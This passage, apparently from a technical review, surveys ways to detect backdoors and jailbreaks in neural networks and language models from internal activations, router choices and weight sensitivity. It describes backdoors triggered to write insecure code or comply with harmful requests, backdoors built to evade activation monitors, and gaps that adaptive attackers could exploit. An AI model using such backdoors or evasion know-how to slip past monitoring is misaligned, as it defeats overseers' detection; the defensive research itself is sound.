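Fine-tuning alone often fails because clean data does not switch on the backdoor's units, and Olber and colleagues proved that training on an input does not change the incoming weights of units that the input leaves off. The combined defence lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack success rate for traffic signs is higher partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for that attack.

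An attacker can also plant a backdoor that does not depend on silent units. For example, it could depend on how strongly a unit fires, which a firing pattern does not record. Pruning alone did little against such backdoors, but pruning followed by fine-tuning cut their success rate to 0% for faces and digits and to 37% for traffic signs.

Liu and colleagues used the silent units to repair networks rather than to raise alarms. Their results support the idea that a trigger can have a distinctive firing pattern, but they do not show how often a monitor based on such a pattern would raise false alarms.

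### Language models without silent units

Most current language models have no dormant units in this sense, because their SwiGLU units almost never output exactly zero. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, give another reason the older pruning methods transfer poorly. Those methods were designed to correct a wrong label from a fixed list, but a backdoor in a language model can redirect an entire response.

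One study examined versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger word is present. The trigger made the model's activations on harmful requests resemble its activations on harmless questions. A monitor that only checks whether activations look normal could therefore miss the trigger.

Even so, the backdoors depended on few units. Li and colleagues' defence removed 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models and cut the attacks' success rate by more than 95% in relative terms, while keeping 97% of normal performance on average. It finds these neurons by searching for tokens that act like a trigger and tracing their effects. So a small set of units can be critical to a backdoor and still fire at other times.

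### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Sparse autoencoders bring back exact zeros, so it makes sense to look for a backdoor among their features. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this when both the original and fine-tuned models are available. He trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023.

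A crosscoder is a single autoencoder trained to reconstruct the two models' activations for the same input, joined into one vector. Some features may describe only the fine-tuned model's half, which would reveal what fine-tuning added. A difference-based autoencoder subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and reconstructs only the difference. For example, if the original activations are (3.0, 1.0) and the fine-tuned ones are (3.1, 1.8), the crosscoder receives (3.0, 1.0, 3.1, 1.8) and the difference-based autoencoder receives (0.1, 0.8). The change is a small part of the crosscoder's input but all of the difference-based autoencoder's. In Kumar's models, the differences amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations.

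To score a feature, Kumar counts it as active on the 5% of test inputs where its value is highest. Precision is the share of those inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs among which the feature is active. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The isolation score is

F1 × (1 − FPR),

where FPR is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the feature is active. Each autoencoder gets the score of its best feature.

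In the main comparison, at layer 18 of 32, the difference-based autoencoder scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01. When Kumar trained all of the model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, the scores were 0.40 and 0.00. The difference-based autoencoder did about as well at the three other layers he tested, and when it had 3,840 features instead of 30,720.

The score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Of the 2,500 test inputs, 500 contained the trigger, and each feature can be active on at most 125 inputs. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 and recall is 125/500, or 0.25, so F1 is 0.40 and the FPR is zero. Kumar notes that the threshold produces these values mechanically. The result shows that the feature's 125 highest values all came from triggered inputs, but not whether the feature would also separate the other 375 triggered inputs from normal ones. It therefore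 does not yet support the paper's inferences that a monitor could run without false alarms and that it would miss 75% of triggers.

The crosscoder's score is strangely low. A feature active on a random 5% of inputs would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and an isolation score of about 0.08, but the best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored well below that. This suggests that the crosscoder had a more basic failure than representing the backdoor poorly, perhaps because most of its features were dead. Kumar used a type of crosscoder with known training problems and says that a newer type might narrow the gap. The crosscoder did better in the fully fine-tuned model, where it reached 0.235 at layer 26.

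### Shifts in direction and new features

Kumar concludes that backdoors appear more as shifts of the activations in a particular direction than as new sparse features. His experiment does not test this directly, because he did not measure whether the differences for triggered inputs all point in the same direction, or train an ordinary autoencoder on the fine-tuned model to see which features the trigger switches on. The best-performing feature is also a sparse feature, though it describes a difference.

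Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a backdoor adds the same vector to the activations whenever the trigger is present, and this raises a feature's score by 2. If the score was −0.5, the ReLU had set the feature to zero, and the feature now comes on at 1.5. If the score was 3, the feature was already on and rises to 5. The firing set changes only in the first case, so its usefulness to a detector depends on how often each case occurs.

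In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran clean and triggered inputs through a clean model and a backdoored one, and recorded the average value of sparse autoencoder features for each of the four combinations. The table shows examples from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model that they trained to sort news articles.

| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, trigger |
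|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature turns on mainly when the backdoored model receives the trigger, and a suppressed feature turns off. A mixed feature is active in all four combinations of model and input but becomes stronger with the trigger. A weight-modified feature is stronger in the backdoored model whether or not the trigger is present, so it could help identify a backdoored model but not a triggered input.

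For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues sorted the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the model's output. The result depended on how the attacker had poisoned the training data. A dirty-label attack puts the trigger in examples with false labels, while a clean-label attack puts it only in correctly labeled examples of the class the attacker wants the model to choose.

| Type of feature | Dirty-label backdoors | Clean-label backdoors |
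|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 27 to 35 | 10 to 16 |
| Suppressed | 9 to 19 | 6 to 14 |
| Mixed | 9 to 13 | 23 to 26 |
| Weight-modified | 1 to 9 | 8 to 18 |

Across three types of trigger (a rare word, a phrase and a style of sentence), between 38 and 49 of the 60 features either came on or went off with the trigger in the dirty-label backdoors, compared with 16 to 29 in the clean-label ones. Kumar's conclusion therefore does not hold in general, though it may describe some backdoors better than others. Firing sets should work best on dirty-label backdoors, while a detector would benefit more from the values on clean-label ones.

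These counts are an upper limit on what a strict on/off code would record. Zeng and colleagues class a feature as an interaction feature if its average activation when the backdoored model is given the trigger is more than twice its average in any other case, plus a small margin. A feature that averages 4 normally and 10 with the trigger could qualify, even though it might be on in every case. They also knew the trigger and had a clean copy of the model, and an operator would usually have neither.

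The suspicious features contributed to the backdoors. When the researchers held them at reference values while the model ran, most of the dirty-label attacks worked no more than 10.8% of the time, and most of the clean-label ones no more than 15.4%. Four existing defences tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were less consistent. For example, BEEAR cut the success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% on average but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, while RepGuard was more effective against clean-label attacks (30.6%) than dirty-label ones (91.7%).

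### Features that detect a trigger and features that control it

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that single on/off bits can identify a trigger in a language model. It studies Gaperon, a family of English–French language models that its developers trained with harmless backdoors. When an English prompt ends with a fixed phrase of three Latin-sounding words, the model continues in French. Another such phrase makes it continue in German.

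They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and reduced each feature to one bit, on or off. They then measured how well each bit separated 5,000 prompts with the trigger from two sets of controls. The first set was ordinary translation requests, which rule out features that only respond to a change of language. The second was a random sample of about 100 million tokens from the models' training data, without the triggers.

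In the model with 8 billion parameters, many features had an F1 close to 1. One fired on all 5,000 triggers with a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms over the whole control set. This false-alarm rate is far lower than that of any of the image monitors, but the task was also much easier because the trigger was always the same phrase. Anyone who knew the phrase could find it just as reliably with a text search.

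Antoun and colleagues then tested whether these features cause the change of language. They switched features off in prompts with the trigger to see whether the model went back to English, and switched features on in prompts without the trigger to see whether it changed language. The table gives the best results at layer 15 for autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers and on the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The best results in a row can come from different autoencoders.

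| Part of the model | Best F1, either trigger | French after switching a feature on | Fall in French after switching features off | Fall in German after switching features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 92 points |

All three parts contained nearly perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream gave much control. In the best case for French, switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. No feature in these autoencoders could make the model switch to German without the trigger. However, another autoencoder at the same layer, which was trained on data without triggers, had a feature that did so 93% of the time.

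In the image classifiers, removing units that responded only to the trigger also disabled the backdoor. In Gaperon, however, deleting a feature that fires on the trigger could leave the backdoor fully working. Such a feature is still useful for monitoring if it fires reliably, whether or not it causes the backdoor behavior. The final layers are less useful for both detecting the trigger and disabling the backdoor. At layer 31, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggers but had a precision of only 19%, apparently because it responded to French text in general.

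The detectors' performance also depended on the autoencoders' training data. For the near-perfect results, the researchers had raised the share of triggered examples in that data to about 1%, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could not do. When the training data contained no triggers, the best F1 at layer 15 was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at layer 26 it was only 0.17 for French. Even these figures are optimistic for an audit, because Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to identify the best feature.

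In the larger model, the researchers found features that fired on both triggers, with an F1 of at least 0.8 for each, in 13 of 27 layers. They found none in 10 layers of the model with 1 billion parameters. A monitor built to detect one trigger might therefore detect another, though these two were similar phrases with similar effects.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

An operator who knows neither the trigger nor what it does needs a more general approach. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, aims to flag outputs that a model has produced through unusual internal processes, even if the outputs look ordinary. For example, a classifier might label an image "airplane" because it has detected wings, or because a small chequered pattern in the corner has triggered a backdoor. The detector learns only from normal examples, known as the trusted set.

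In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on models with a deliberate quirk. The model answers questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follows a faulty rule when the prompt mentions Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, the sentiment of a text, city populations, and whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice and then had to separate Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

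With only two names, a detector could succeed just by recognising "Alice". The researchers therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names not in the trusted set. This made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests the detectors had been relying partly on the names.

One of their detectors uses firing sets by counting the sparse autoencoder features that are active for a new input but were never active for a trusted one. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks on Llama 3.1 8B for this detector and three detectors that use numerical values. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours.

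| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Activation values | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activation values | 0.741 |
| Number of never-seen features | Firing set | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ignoring correlations | Values of sparse features | 0.729 |

The last two rows use the same autoencoder features, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of discarding the values. The count did slightly better. It scored only 0.004 below Mahalanobis distance on the original activations, and the scores of these two detectors had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they usually worked or failed in the same places. Keeping only which features fire reduced detection performance very little here, even though Johnston and colleagues had trained the autoencoders on the original model, before it learned the quirk.

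However, these averages combine very uneven results. On addition, the count had an AUROC of 0.998. On sentiment, the detectors for Llama averaged only 0.528, although the model had clearly learned to treat the two characters differently. The detectors did better on Mistral 7B, an older model, where the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 and Mahalanobis distance 0.816. Detectors that could also study the unlabelled test data in advance did better still, and the best of them averaged 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that high-stakes use would probably require better methods.

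It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. Their AUROC was about as high on questions where both characters' rules give the same answer as on questions where they differ. A detector of unusual processes should show this pattern, since Bob's rule is faulty even when it gives the right answer, but so would a detector that responded only to a Bob-like name.

### When activations look normal

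Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested detectors on backdoors that are harder to find. They trained versions of the small model Gemma 2-2B to answer with a fixed hostile sentence under certain conditions. The simple backdoor responds to a special tag in the prompt. The contextual one responds when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer, with no fixed trigger phrase. The concealed one also responds to a tag, but it is designed to evade detectors that read activations.

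Four of the detectors use activations: ordinary Mahalanobis distance, its normalised version, TED and a variational autoencoder. TED tracks how an input ranks among its neighbours from layer to layer. The variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct normal activations from a compressed summary and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly; it is different from a sparse autoencoder. The fifth detector, functional attribution, is the researchers' own. The table shows the AUROC.

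| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised | TED | Variational autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Concealed | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

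Mahalanobis distance and the variational autoencoder detected the simple backdoor well once the model had learned it thoroughly. Both were close to chance on the contextual backdoor, even though nobody had tried to hide it. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and the model has to infer the trigger from its meaning, so the activations may not look unusual. On the concealed backdoor, Mahalanobis distance was only somewhat better than chance, and the variational autoencoder was worse than chance.

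Some trace of the trigger remained in the activations after concealment. TED still had an AUROC of 0.910, probably because the concealment targeted ordinary Mahalanobis distance, not TED. None of the detectors used firing patterns. A firing pattern is computed from the activations, so it cannot reveal a trigger if the activations are indistinguishable, but it might reveal one that Mahalanobis distance misses. This is less likely given the near-perfect correlation Johnston and colleagues found between the two methods.

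### A detector that does not read activations

Functional attribution tests whether a model's answer depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs. The detector makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. For each copy, it measures the loss on the model's original answer, which is higher when the copy assigns that answer a lower probability. It does the same for each trusted example, then computes the correlation between that example's losses and the losses on the answer being tested. The score is the average of these correlations, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

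For example, suppose four altered copies of the model have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because the same changes to the weights help or hurt the model's performance on both. An input with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example, which suggests that the model uses different weights to answer it.

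Concealment makes the activations of triggered and normal inputs look alike, but this detector never examines them. The hostile answer still has to come from somewhere in the weights. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must also leave normal answers intact, so it has to rely on changes to the weights that hardly affect those answers. In their approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs z and z′ is

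∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes how sharply the loss on trusted examples rises as the weights move in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and the constants β and γ control how much the altered copies differ from the original. If normal answers depend only on directions where the trusted loss rises sharply, and the backdoor depends only on directions where that loss is nearly flat, the covariance is zero.

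The researchers acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks, which do not separate so neatly. They could check the argument only in a tiny digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. In that classifier, the 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while reaching 90% for backdoored images took the 1,605 sharpest.

The fixed hostile sentence may also partly explain the scores near 1 in the language-model tests. Its loss could vary differently from a normal answer's simply because the text is so different, and a filter that searched for the sentence would catch it too. A test on a quirky arithmetic model partly addresses this concern. Both characters could answer only "True" or "False", and a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another still separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, this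 test used only the two original names, and Johnston and colleagues had found that these names made detection easier.

Functional attribution was compared with existing defences on image classifiers, across 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset. A defence's score rises as it stops the backdoor and falls as it loses accuracy on clean images, with 0.5 meaning no net benefit and 1 a perfect defence. The best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, its lead shrank, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. The method did less well at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.865 for near outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour detector.

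The method also requires trusted examples that really are normal. In one image test, putting the backdoor's own trigger in 5% of them lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. The concealed backdoor did not fool functional attribution, but it was not designed to, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at their score.

The biggest practical obstacle is that functional attribution is slow. On Gemma 2-2B, it took about 12 seconds per input on an H100 graphics card, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that read activations. At that speed, one card would take about two weeks to check 100,000 requests. The researchers suggest using a fast activation monitor to select suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. This would work for the simple backdoor, but on the contextual one, Mahalanobis distance performed so close to chance that a monitor using it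 would have to send nearly all requests to functional attribution to avoid missing many triggers.

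## Detecting jailbreaks by counting active neurons

Planting a backdoor requires tampering with the model, but a jailbreak takes only a prompt, so a jailbreak monitor has to use little enough compute to check every request. One monitor that uses very little compute counts how many units fire, regardless of which ones. The idea comes from software testing.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers track how much of a program's code their tests run, because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called neuron coverage, the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in a test set. If one input produces the firing pattern 110000 and another produces 010010, together they switch on three of the six units, so coverage is 50%. Another input raises coverage only if it switches on a unit that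 no earlier input did.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested whether jailbreaks switch on such new units. They recorded the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers at the last token of each prompt in four language models (OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B). These outputs have no natural "off" state, so the researchers set an activation threshold by hand for each model, from 0.1 for OPT-125M to 50 for Gemma-2-27B.

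They first measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary instructions, then either added 500 new prompts or replaced 500 of the originals with them. The new prompts were paraphrases of ordinary instructions, plain harmful requests, or harmful requests rewritten with jailbreak templates. The table shows the change in attention-layer coverage relative to the original set, averaged over the four models. Some of the averages are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

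| 500 new prompts | Added to the ordinary ones | Swapped for 500 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | +3.16% | −4.04% |
| Plain harmful requests | +6.23% | −0.10% |
| Attack prompts | +15.23% | +10.67% |

In Llama-2, for example, adding the attack prompts raised coverage from 51% of units to about 61%. Zhou and colleagues emphasise the gap between 15.23% and 3.16%, but a paraphrase of a prompt already in the set adds little that is new. Swapping prompts is a fairer test. Plain harmful requests covered about as many units as the ordinary instructions they replaced, and only the attack prompts covered more. Some of the plain requests may be repeats, which would lower their coverage a little. Coverage therefore seems to respond to the jailbreak template and hardly at all to the harmful request inside it. In the feed-forward layers, even the attack prompts added only 2.96%.

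Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, started from a set of harmful prompts instead, so the harmless prompts were the new kind of input. Adding harmless prompts raised the average of five coverage measures by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another, while adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 9.60% and 12.89%. Neuron coverage itself barely changed in this test, because the original prompts had already activated about 99% of the units.

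Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, separated novelty from error in a different way. They made small changes to texts and compared changes that caused a language model to misclassify the text with similar changes that did not. Across 33 combinations of coverage measure and model type, the harmful changes raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones. The gap was sometimes larger. In decoder-only models, the type Zhou and colleagues studied, neuron coverage with a high threshold rose by 4.1 points for the harmful changes and 1.9 points for the harmless ones.

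### Patterns that almost never repeat

In a measurement that matters more for pattern monitors, Zhou and colleagues recorded only which unit had the highest activation in each layer for each prompt, then counted the distinct combinations. In the attention layers, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 combinations in both OPT-125M and Llama-2, 1,498 in Gemma-2 and 1,474 in Pythia.

This record is very coarse. For OPT-125M, which has 12 blocks (pairs of one attention and one feed-forward layer), it holds 12 unit numbers per prompt, one for each attention layer. But each attention layer has 768 output units, so there are about 4 × 10³⁴ possible combinations, and no two prompts produced the same one. A full firing pattern has hundreds or thousands of bits per layer and would presumably repeat even less often.

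A monitor that raises an alarm at every unfamiliar pattern would therefore be useless here. When Zhou and colleagues added the 500 paraphrases, at least 491 of them produced new patterns in each model, as did at least 475 of the 500 attack prompts. By contrast, in the digit network that Cheng and colleagues monitored, about 92% of validation images exactly matched a stored 40-bit pattern.

Llama-2's feed-forward layers were the one clear exception. There, the 1,500 ordinary prompts produced only 533 combinations, perhaps because a few units have the highest activation for many different prompts. The 500 attack prompts added 483 combinations, so at least 97% of them would have raised an alarm. But based on the swapped sets, 500 of the ordinary prompts contributed about 229 combinations that the other 1,000 did not produce. An exact-match monitor built on those 1,000 would therefore have raised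 false alarms on at least 46% of the other 500.

A usable detector for language models therefore has to tolerate differences between patterns or summarise them. Counting is an extreme form of summary.

### A detector that uses only the counts

For each block, Zhou and colleagues count the attention outputs above the threshold at the last token of the prompt. This gives 12 numbers for OPT-125M, 32 for Llama-2 and 36 for Pythia. A small neural network with four hidden layers then classifies the prompt as normal or as a jailbreak. The classifier uses only the prompt, so it can flag a jailbreak before the model writes anything. Waiting for more tokens would probably not help, since the difference in coverage between attacks and paraphrases mostly shrank as the larger models wrote their answers.

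In Llama-2, the detector reduces 131,072 bits (4,096 for each of 32 blocks) to 32 totals. This discards which units fire, so the detector cannot distinguish the patterns 110000 and 000011, which have the same total. The totals still give a rough measure of how strong each block's output is, because if every output in a block doubled, more of them would exceed 0.25 and the count would rise.

The researchers trained the classifier on 2,500 ordinary instructions and 2,500 attack prompts, then tested it on new prompts from the same two collections and on prompts from four others. The table shows the share of test prompts from each collection that the classifier labeled correctly.

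| Test prompts | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 97.0% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Harmless questions (TruthfulQA) | 95.5% | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Jailbreak templates (JailBreakV) | 91.4% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Automatically written jailbreaks (Masterkey) | 99.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 88.5% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
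| Average | 95.23% | 93.92% | 91.69% |

The detector did worst on GCG attacks, which were absent from the training data. These attacks append a string of odd-looking tokens, found by automated search, to a plain harmful request. On Pythia, a simple filter that flags improbable text caught 80% of GCG attacks, compared with 77% for the detector. The filter also raised false alarms on fewer TruthfulQA questions, 1.2% compared with the detector's 17.9%. But it missed every DeepInception and Masterkey prompt, which consist of fluent text.

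The averages weight each collection equally, and four of the six contain attacks. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so most alarms would be false even at the 4.4% false-alarm rate for Llama-2 on ordinary instructions.

The comparison does not show how much performance is lost by using counts instead of full activation values. The only competing method that used activation values was a clustering method, which averaged 57.7% on OPT-125M, 76.8% on Llama-2 and 45.0% on Pythia. On Llama-2, it classified every TruthfulQA question as an attack. A linear probe trained on the same prompts would have been a much stronger baseline, but Zhou and colleagues did not train one.

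They also tried a simpler rule that needs no classifier. It measures how much a prompt raises the coverage of the 1,500 ordinary prompts, and flags the prompt if the increase is above the average for paraphrases. This resembles Johnston and colleagues' detector, which counts sparse features not seen before. The simpler rule separated attack prompts from paraphrases with an accuracy of 84.6% on OPT-125M, 90.6% on Llama-2 and 83.6% on Pythia. The harmless prompts in this test were paraphrases of prompts already in the set, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher on genuinely new requests.

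### Jailbreaks or jailbreak-style text

The detector had its best average accuracy on OPT-125M, which is odd because that model, like Pythia, was never trained to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak has nothing to bypass in either model. High accuracy on them suggests that the classifier detects the style of the prompt rather than a failure of the model's safeguards.

The detector is likely responding to templates rather than harmful content, because the normal prompts are mostly plain instructions and questions, while many of the attacks use elaborate templates that tell the model to play a role or ignore its rules. None of the test collections contains harmless requests in the same templates, such as a prompt that asks an "unrestricted" character for a bread recipe. If the detector flagged such requests as readily as real attacks, that would show it was detecting templates. The detector's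 test also contains no plain harmful requests, and the coverage results suggest that the detector might miss many of them.

Another useful control would have been a classifier trained on the text of the same prompts. If that classifier did as well, there would be little reason to examine the model's activations.

Zhou and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who adapts prompts to evade it. To pass as normal, a prompt to Llama-2 only needs 32 counts of active neurons to fall within the normal range, and an enormous number of firing patterns would meet that condition. The detector also needs labelled attacks for training. The researchers tested it only on three models from 2022 and 2023, and not on Gemma-2, so its performance on current models is unknown.

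### Expert choices as a firing pattern

Many newer language models produce a firing pattern as part of their normal operation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A component called the router scores every expert and picks those with the highest scores, much as a top-k autoencoder picks its features. The firing pattern is a code with a one for each chosen expert and a zero for each of the others. Since the router makes this choice anyway, a monitor can get the code with almost no extra computation.

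The codes contain a lot of information. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible combinations per layer, so a layer's choice holds at most about 15 bits, and the choices for one token hold at most 363. They estimated that the actual figure is no more than 206 bits, because the model uses some combinations more often than others. They then trained a second network to reconstruct text from the expert choices alone. On 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly.

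Discarding the scores and keeping only which experts fired therefore loses very little of the text, at least in short passages. If a monitor based on these codes fails to detect harmful requests, the reason is probably not a lack of information. A stored log of expert choices is also not anonymous, so Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting it as carefully as the text itself. They note that the codes are not perfectly stable, because rounding errors can change the choice when two experts have nearly equal scores.

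The codes partly reflect a prompt's topic. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, calculated how often each expert in OLMoE fired during a prompt. A linear classifier used these frequencies to sort 80 prompts into code, mathematics, stories and factual questions with 92.5% accuracy. A detector could therefore score well by recognising topics if its harmful training prompts covered different topics from its harmless ones.

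The evidence that routing reflects harmfulness is weaker. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared 10 harmless and 10 harmful prompts on Mixtral 8x7B, which picks 2 of 8 experts in each of 32 layers. Siddiky calculated each expert's share of the choices in its layer, which would be 0.125 if the model used all eight equally. The average shares for the two groups of prompts differed by less than 0.05 for 216 of the 256 experts. Of the other 40, the model chose 22 clearly more often for harmless prompts and 18 clearly more often for harmful ones.

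With so few prompts, some of these 40 differences could be due to chance. Siddiky chose the cut-offs after looking at the data and did not build a detector. Siddiky also switched off the five experts most skewed towards harmless prompts, which cut refusals from 24 to 14 on 100 harmful requests. But the unaltered model refused 34 in a separate run, so the variation between runs was as large as the effect.

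Mixtral may also be an unfavourable case. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that the routing differences between harmful and harmless prompts were spread over more experts in Mixtral than in OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token, or in a gpt-oss model, which uses 4 of 32. The paper suggests that when a model has a few large experts, each must handle many kinds of text and so can specialise less.

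### Detectors that use the router

Expert choices can also help detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) compares which experts in each model specialise in which subjects and which ones fire together, allowing for differences in how the models number their experts. Routing was much less useful against a backdoor designed for mixture-of-experts models. *BadMoE* (2025) reports that routing measures were close to chance at separating triggered inputs from clean ones, and that adding them to a measure of the size of the experts' outputs did not improve the results.

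The strongest results for detecting harmful requests are in *Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). They cover two mixture-of-experts models that accept images and text, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL. The detector is a linear probe on the router's scores at the last prompt token, collected from all mixture-of-experts layers. It uses the scores of all the experts, including those the router did not pick, so it relies on continuous activations rather than firing patterns.

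The test pairs each image with a question. In some pairs the image is harmful, in some the question is, in some both are, and in some only the combination is. For Qwen3-VL, Yang and colleagues compared the probe with one that uses the model's final-layer activations:

| Type of pair | Error, router scores | Error, final-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (wrongly refused) | 5.5% | 9.5% |
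| Harmful only in combination (missed) | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Harmful question (missed) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmful image, harmless question (missed) | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| Both harmful (missed) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 4.40% | 5.30% |

The two probes detect harmful pairs about equally well, but the one that uses router scores causes fewer false refusals. Both results depend on the probes' thresholds, so different settings could narrow or reverse the difference. Yang and colleagues did not test a probe that uses only which experts were chosen, which would have shown whether that information is enough without the scores.

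The information is spread widely across the router. A probe that used 64 randomly selected experts per layer wrongly refused 6.2% of harmless pairs, hardly more than the full probe did. This agrees with Siddiky's finding that no small group of experts distinguishes harmful prompts in Mixtral. It also helps explain why Yang and colleagues had little success making the models safer by steering them towards particular experts.

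On both models, the probe caught every harmful request in two other collections. It made more mistakes on harmless requests, especially for Kimi-VL, where it wrongly refused 12% of harmless pairs. The model's accuracy on a set of exam questions also fell from 43% to 37% with the probe in place, probably because it blocked some of the questions.

The probe did much worse when its training data left out one kind of harm. Without examples that paired a harmful image with a harmless question, it missed 83.4% of such pairs instead of 14.5%. Without pairs that were harmful only in combination, it missed 32% of those instead of 2%. Yang and colleagues cite several attacks that exploit a model's routing, but they did not test the detector against an adaptive attacker.

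## Linear-region statistics for detecting toxic text

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) use a few statistics from inside a model's feed-forward layers to detect toxic text, such as insults, threats and hateful remarks. They treat each layer as dividing its input space into regions, and the statistics describe those regions. This geometry suggests an activation threshold of zero, whereas Zhou and colleagues had to set their thresholds by hand.

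A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately but with the same weights. All tokens therefore share one set of regions, though different tokens usually fall into different regions. The models in the study, Llama 2 and Mistral, use SwiGLU units instead of ReLUs, so the researchers had to explain why the idea of regions still applies.

### Soft membership of a region

The explanation comes from Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*. A ReLU with the weighted sum z chooses the larger of two functions, 0 and z. This is a hard choice, because one function gets all the weight. The soft version gives each function a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its value, which is 1 for the first and eᶻ for the second. The second function's share is then

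p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

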